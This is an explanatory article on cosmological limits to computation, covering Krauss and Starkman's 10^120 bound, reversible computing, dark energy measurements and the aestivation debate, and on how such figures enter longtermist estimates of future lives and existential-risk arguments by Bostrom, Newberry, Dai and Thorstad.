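The holographic bound gives the horizon an entropy of π(1/Ht_P)² in units of k, or about 3 × 10^122 bits. Krauss and Starkman emphasize that their limit is well below this. If all the energy inside the horizon, including dark energy, became heat at the de Sitter temperature, its entropy would exactly equal the horizon's. But only matter, a fraction Ω_m of the energy, can be used, and they calculate that only 1/64 of that can be collected. Their limit is therefore Ω_m/64 of the horizon's entropy, or about one part in 220.

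Gurses derives a limit directly from the horizon's entropy. A civilization inside one horizon can't dispose of more entropy than the horizon can hold, so it can perform at most about 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations. This limit is weaker than Krauss and Starkman's, but it doesn't depend on how the civilization collects energy or on the de Sitter temperature being the lowest available. Gurses points out that a black hole with nearly the maximum charge or spin would be colder than the horizon, so a computer could in principle use less energy by dumping its heat there.

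### Reversible steps

Krauss and Starkman's limit counts only erasures, but a reversible computer could keep reusing the harvested energy. The limit is therefore less robust than Krauss suggested when he told Physics World that simple laws of physics put "robust constraints on life, and technology", even technology we know nothing about.

By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, such a machine with 3.5 × 10^67 joules could perform 2 × 10^101 steps per second and would pass the limit of 1.35 × 10^120 after about 200 billion years. This time doesn't depend on the amount of energy, because each joule allows 2/πħ steps per second and 2π/(ħH ln 2) erasures in total. The number of steps equals the total number of erasures after a time π²/(H ln 2), about 14 times the present age of the universe. A machine that saved its energy until erasures required the least possible energy would still have to wait for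 the microwave background to cool, and Ćirković and Radujkov expect other sources of light to keep the surroundings warm for much longer.

In their 2000 paper, Krauss and Starkman accept that under some assumptions reversible computing allows infinitely many computations with finite energy. But they object that a civilization with finite matter has finite memory, so it must eventually overwrite something to observe anything new or begin a new calculation. In their view, a mind that only reshuffled the same data forever would not count as alive.

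That is a good argument against infinite computation, but it doesn't bring the limit back to 10^120. A memory of only 400 bits has 2.6 × 10^120 possible states, and a reversible counter can step through all of them without erasing anything. A machine with a realistic memory could visit vastly more than 10^120 states before repeating itself. How far a real machine could exceed the limit depends on how often it has to erase bits, whether to correct errors or to make room for new data. If it erased one bit per thousand steps, it could perform a thousand times as many steps as Krauss and Starkman allow.

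### If dark energy changes

Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. Krauss and Starkman assume a constant density, which means w = −1. If w is below −1, the density grows as space expands, and so do H and the temperature of the horizon. Krauss and Starkman say that the limit is then much stricter. Erasing a bit takes more energy the later it is done, so it is better to compute early and locally. At w = −1.2, scattered machines could do up to 10^10 times as much computation as a central computer.

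If w stays above −1, the density and temperature both fall, with no minimum. As long as w also remains below −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and the matter within reach is still finite. But the energy needed for each erasure falls towards zero, so a finite supply could in principle allow any number of erasures. Krauss and Starkman's 2000 argument against endless life in any expanding universe still applies. It rests on failing alarm clocks and lost contact with the surroundings, and it gives no figure like 10^120.

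Recent observations favour a changing w. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies to measure how fast the universe has expanded at different times. As *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) recounts, the DESI team's 2025 results on their own showed only a weak preference for changing dark energy. When they were combined with data from the microwave background, the preference rose to 3.1σ. A deviation that large would arise by chance about once in 500 cases, and physicists usually require 5σ before announcing a discovery.

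The evidence has grown little since. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which adds measurements of hydrogen gas in the distant universe, gives 2.7σ with the microwave background and 3.2σ when exploding stars (supernovae) are included. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), from the separate Dark Energy Survey, reports between 2.3σ and 3.2σ depending on which kind of data is left out, always with w above −1 today. *Supernovae Unite* (Tucker, 2026) combines 2,884 supernovae with the other data and reports 3.3σ. But a Bayesian comparison of the same data, which penalizes a theory for extra adjustable quantities, only weakly supports a changing w. *Study of dynamical dark energy* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests five formulas for how w might change and reports between 2.1σ and 3.7σ. The data best fit a w that was below −1 in the past and is above it now.

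The future depends on how w will change, which the data can't show. Tucker's best fit is w = −0.861 − 0.60(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today. If this formula continued to hold, w would rise above −1/3 before distances doubled. The acceleration would end, and there would no longer be an event horizon or a minimum temperature. But astronomers chose the formula because it describes the past conveniently, and w could just as well level off or return to −1. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) adds that measurements of the expansion can't distinguish changing dark energy from gravity that departs from Einstein's theory.

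A commenter on the blog post *Moore's Law* objected to the 2004 paper, arguing that a civilization able to convert dark energy into matter or radiation could change the expansion of the universe. Krauss and Starkman hold that nobody can extract useful work from dark energy while its density stays constant, so there is no known mechanism for the conversion.

*Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will eventually reverse and the universe will collapse. Dyson thought that life in a collapsing universe could not escape being "fried". But *The Beginning and the End* quotes the physicist David Deutsch on the "omega-point" theory, a class of models in which a collapsing universe allows unlimited memory and unlimited computational steps before the end.

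## How the figures are used in longtermist arguments

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, partly because it could contain so many lives. Some longtermists estimate how many by asking how much energy a civilization could reach, how many operations that energy would allow, how many minds those operations could run, and how many lifetimes would result. Assigning value to those lives then requires a moral theory. Krauss and Starkman suggest a similar calculation. If consciousness involves information processing, their limit on computation could be converted into a limit on future consciousness, provided the minimum number of bits per second a conscious being needs were known.

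### From stars to lives

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain 10^13 stars, and assumed that machines around each star could perform 10^42 operations per second. He estimated that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17 operations per second, so the supercluster could run 10^38 minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 per second. For a future without digital minds, he assumed 10^10 people per star, which still gives a loss of more than 10^13 potential lives per second.

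The assumed computing power is modest. If the machines used the Sun's whole output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts, they would have about 4 × 10^-16 joules for each operation, roughly what Gurses gives for one switching event in a 2023 logic gate. Bostrom set aside a much higher estimate, 10^46 lives per century, which Ćirković had based on the rate at which entropy increases. He did so because it assumed that a civilization could use all the lost entropy, and no known technology comes close to doing so.

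Bostrom concludes from figures like these that utilitarians should concentrate on reducing existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limits its potential. He puts this ahead of speed, which the figures seem to make all-important, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades would therefore waste only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction would waste all of it. If the resources last a billion years, raising the chance of ever using them by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding a delay of 1% of that time, or ten million years.

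This argument depends on a moral theory that adds up well-being across people and doesn't heavily discount the future. On a "person-affecting" view, which gives no weight to creating extra happy people, extinction is bad mainly because it shortens existing lives. Bostrom puts that loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. He adds that these people might live long enough to share in the resources of space, which would give someone with a person-affecting view a reason to want fast progress as well as safety.

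In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom extended the estimate to every star that a civilization from Earth could reach. Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 10^20 stars, and at half the speed of light about 3% as many. He imagined surrounding each star with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures most of its light, and using the power for 10^47 operations per second. That is close to the Landauer limit at room temperature: the Sun's output could erase 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second at 300 K. Stars shine for about 10^18 seconds, so the total is

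10^20 stars × 10^47 operations per second × 10^18 seconds = 10^85 operations.

Bostrom then assumed that emulating a human brain (simulating it in enough detail to reproduce its thinking) takes 10^18 operations per second. A hundred years is about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so one life takes roughly 10^27 operations, and 10^85 operations are enough for 10^58 lives. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the same two totals. For biological humans, Bostrom assumed that a tenth of the stars have a habitable planet, each with a billion people for a billion years, which makes 10^35 lives. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) repeats these figures, with the stated assumption that there is no other civilization in the observable universe.

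Converting operations into a number of minds is much less certain than the physics. If an emulation needs a thousand times more computing than Bostrom assumed, the total falls to 10^55 lives, which hardly affects the argument. But if emulations are not conscious, or their lives have no moral weight, only the biological estimate of 10^35 lives is left.

### The gap between 10^85 and 10^120

Bostrom meant 10^85 as a lower bound. He based it on stars and on machine designs that had been outlined, without using Lloyd's estimate or Krauss and Starkman's. He also listed ways the true number could be larger, including reversible computing, colder computers and other sources of energy such as dark matter.

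Lloyd's 10^120 counts operations that could already have happened, so it can't be used to estimate how many lives the future could hold. Krauss and Starkman's 1.35 × 10^120 is more comparable to Bostrom's figure, because both count irreversible operations in the future, but it is 35 orders of magnitude larger.

| | Bostrom's lower bound | Krauss and Starkman's limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4 × 10^64 joules | 3.5 × 10^67 joules | about 10^3 |
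| Temperature | 300 K | 2.8 × 10^-30 K | about 10^32 |
| Bits erased | 10^85 | 1.35 × 10^120 | about 10^35 |

The energy figures differ because Bostrom uses only starlight, while Krauss and Starkman convert all matter into energy. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, and stars make up less than 1% of the matter within reach. Converting all the matter that probes could reach at 99% of the speed of light would yield about 50,000 times Bostrom's energy. Krauss and Starkman's total is only about 900 times Bostrom's, because their civilization draws on a smaller region and loses most of the energy to redshift as it is sent back.

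At 10^27 operations per life, the Krauss–Starkman limit would allow 10^93 lives. But a very cold computer sheds its waste heat very slowly. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilization the size of a supercluster, about 160 million light years in radius, which uses all its ordinary matter as fuel. At 10^-30 K it could erase 10^115 bits, but it would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from each one. The whole computation would take something like 10^130 years. Protons may decay long before that, which would destroy the matter the computer is made of.

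At 10^-8 K, which Sandberg and his co-authors consider more realistic, the same civilization could erase 10^93 bits over 6 × 10^44 years. If protons last only 10^33 years, it would have to use up its fuel within that time, which means running at about 8 × 10^-6 K. Sandberg and his co-authors give 10^80 erasures for this case, but the power, time and temperature they list imply about 10^90. These totals are for a single supercluster, yet even 10^90 is well above Bostrom's figure for the whole reachable universe.

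### Computing now or later

A computer in deep space can already run at about 3 K, which accounts for a factor of 100 in the temperature ratio. The remaining factor of 10^30 requires waiting about 1.4 trillion years for the universe to cool. Sandberg and his co-authors argue that a patient civilization would save its energy until then. With a gain that large, the mass of the Earth would eventually power more computation than the observable universe could today.

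They offer this as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. Advanced civilizations may have settled large regions long ago and gone dormant until the universe is colder. This is the aestivation hypothesis, named after an animal's sleep through a hot summer.

Charles Bennett, the pioneer of reversible computing, rejected the argument with two colleagues. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that it assumes a computer can dump its entropy only into the cosmic background radiation. Today's universe is full of other places to put it. A computer could run an engine between a hot body and a cold one, use the work to erase bits, and push their entropy into the cold body. It could continue until the two bodies reached the same temperature. If their combined entropy starts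 at S and can rise to S_max, the number of bits erased is

(S_max − S)/(k ln 2).

The temperature of the background radiation doesn't appear in this formula, so a civilization gains nothing by waiting for it to fall. Erasing bits this way also doesn't reduce what the civilization can do later, because the energy stays in the two bodies and no entropy escapes into space.

Waiting pays only when a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference in temperature, or other imbalance, within it. Its store of matter is then at a single temperature T_R, and the only useful difference left is between the store and the background radiation at temperature T. For a store with constant heat capacity C, the number of bits it can erase is

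(C/k ln 2)[T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)].

When T is far below T_R, this grows in proportion to 1/T, as Sandberg and his co-authors expected. A civilization that kept using the difference as soon as it appeared would gain almost nothing after the first round, because its store would cool along with the universe. Bennett and colleagues argue that even at this stage it could postpone the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a container and treating it as another cold body.

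Their reply removes the reason to stay dormant today. It doesn't rule out the large gain at the end, though they doubt the gain would hold in a more realistic model. Heat would pass into the background more slowly as the radiation thinned out, and there might be too few photons to carry it away. A photon mass far too small for present experiments to detect would also matter at such low temperatures.

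The dispute affects what counts as waste. Sandberg and his co-authors consider starlight a minor loss, since nearly all of a star's mass remains. Bennett and his co-authors are more concerned with entropy that escapes into the background radiation, because that escape is irreversible. They see the falling temperature as a further reason for a civilization to take control of matter early, even if it has no immediate use for the matter.

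### Is 10^120 too small to matter?

In 2014 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued that a limit of about 10^120 operations might be a reason to care less about astronomical waste. He imagines a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, and an egoist. Neither yet knows how much computation the universe allows, and both think the limit is equally likely to be 10^120 operations or a vastly larger number. They agree that if the limit is 10^120, the utilitarian will give the egoist his entire wealth of $1 million, and if it is the larger number, the egoist will pay the utilitarian $100,000. The utilitarian accepts these unfavorable terms because almost everything he values lies in the larger universe.

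Dai applies this to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom and Ord had proposed that such a person imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability of being true. Delegates who care about astronomical waste would trade away their votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Our universe looks like a small one because its expansion is accelerating, so those delegates would have no votes left here. The person should then largely ignore astronomical waste.

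Nobody actually made such a bargain, so the argument works only if people should keep deals they would have made before learning the facts. Dai still cared about astronomical waste, and he said the result had made him more sceptical of the moral parliament. In a 2018 follow-up, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument and suggests looking for sources of value much greater than anything our universe could hold.

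For this argument, it matters whether our universe's computation has a limit, but not whether that limit is 10^85 or 10^120, because both are negligible beside the larger universe in the bargain. Krauss and Starkman's limit covers only erasures and assumes constant dark energy, so it is weak evidence that we live in one of Dai's small universes.

### Possible and expected lives

Bostrom's 10^58 is the number of lives that could exist if everything went well. To decide what to do now, a longtermist needs the expected number, which is the sum of each possible total multiplied by its probability. Newberry (2021) estimates it at about 10^30 in *How many lives does the future hold?*

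He estimates how many lives each region could support per century and multiplies by how long they might continue. Eleven billion lives per century on Earth for a million years comes to about 10^14 lives. The Sun gives off two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so he estimates that the Solar System could support 2 × 10^19 lives per century, or about 10^27 in total. Filling the Milky Way would raise the total to about 10^36, and filling every galaxy within reach would raise it to about 10^45, or 10^54 with digital minds.

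The expected number is far below the largest of these because Newberry gives the most populous futures very little weight. A one-in-a-million chance of filling the Milky Way is enough to produce 10^30 expected lives. For the total to stay that low, the chance of filling all the reachable galaxies with biological people has to be below about one in 10^15. That is hard to reconcile with his view that it would be unduly sceptical to think intergalactic travel close to impossible, and his scenarios would support a much higher figure.

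Newberry also describes a very sceptical reader, who gives full settlement of the Solar System a one-in-10,000 chance, rules out settlement beyond it, and expects almost no digital minds. He reports 10^28 expected lives for this reader, but multiplying the inputs gives about 10^23. Even the lower figure is a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

### Risk and population

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists' estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are too high by many orders of magnitude. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a future with more happy people is better.

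His first objection concerns cumulative risk. In 2013 Bostrom considered a future in which humanity stays on Earth for a billion years and 10^16 people live. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^8 lives. That reduction is in the total risk over the billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher, and people alive today have little control over the risks of distant centuries.

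Thorstad's second objection is that longtermists ignore background risk, the dangers that remain after they have reduced a particular one. Suppose that V people live in each century and that the risk of extinction is always r per century. The expected number of future lives is then about

V(1 − r)/r.

Thorstad applies this to estimates based on Newberry's scenarios:

| Region | Lives without extinction | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 1% | Risk of 0.1% |
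|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

By the same formula, a constant risk of 1% would cut Bostrom's 10^58 lives to about 10^51.

If V is the number of lives per century and r is the usual risk per century, lowering the risk by an amount d in this century alone adds dV/r expected lives. With 10^10 people per century on Earth, a reduction of one percentage point is worth 10^10 lives if the usual risk is 1%, but only 5 × 10^8 if it is 20%. Each reduction is worth less in a more dangerous world because a later disaster is likely to undo the benefit. Thorstad reworks an earlier study of a $250 billion programme to reduce biological risks by 1%. In one of the study's models, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a total risk of 20% per century and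 a benefit limited to this century, he gets $35,000 to $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

Longtermists reply that risk may not stay constant. Under the "time of perils" hypothesis, risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If so, surviving this century would secure most of the future, and Bostrom's calculation would be roughly right. Even a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true would leave an expected 10^56 of Bostrom's 10^58 lives. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far, because thousands of generations would each have to make sacrifices for their successors. The reply also relies on small probabilities of enormous benefits, which should not dominate a choice under some decision theories. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends an earlier model by Thorstad to cover risks that change over time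 and different ways in which the value of the future might grow.

Thorstad's third objection is that longtermists often calculate how many people a region could support, but people may choose to have far fewer children. Fertility is already below replacement level in most rich countries. Thorstad cites a projection that if worldwide fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

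Thorstad finds a similar problem in a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which settlers spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending on survival does more good than spending on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad instead assumes that each colony grows for a thousand years before sending settlers to the next star, five light years away. The risk then has to be below about 0.15% per century.

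A higher physical limit on computation doesn't resolve the objection about cumulative risk. It helps with background risk only if it allows more people to live in each century, because V in the formula is lives per century. Energy that only lasts longer adds almost nothing, since humanity would probably be extinct before using it. Most of the gap between 10^85 and 10^120 has the same problem, because it depends on waiting about 14 billion centuries for the universe to cool. The gain of 10^30 would make up for the risk of extinction during the wait only if that risk stayed below about five in a billion per century.

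Physical limits don't affect the objection about population, because people who choose small families won't fill the space available. But Thorstad accepts that a digital population programmed to value expansion would be far more likely than humans to use much of the available capacity. Someone who wants the largest possible population might then put the safety of digital minds ahead of the safety of humans, an implication Thorstad leaves readers to judge.
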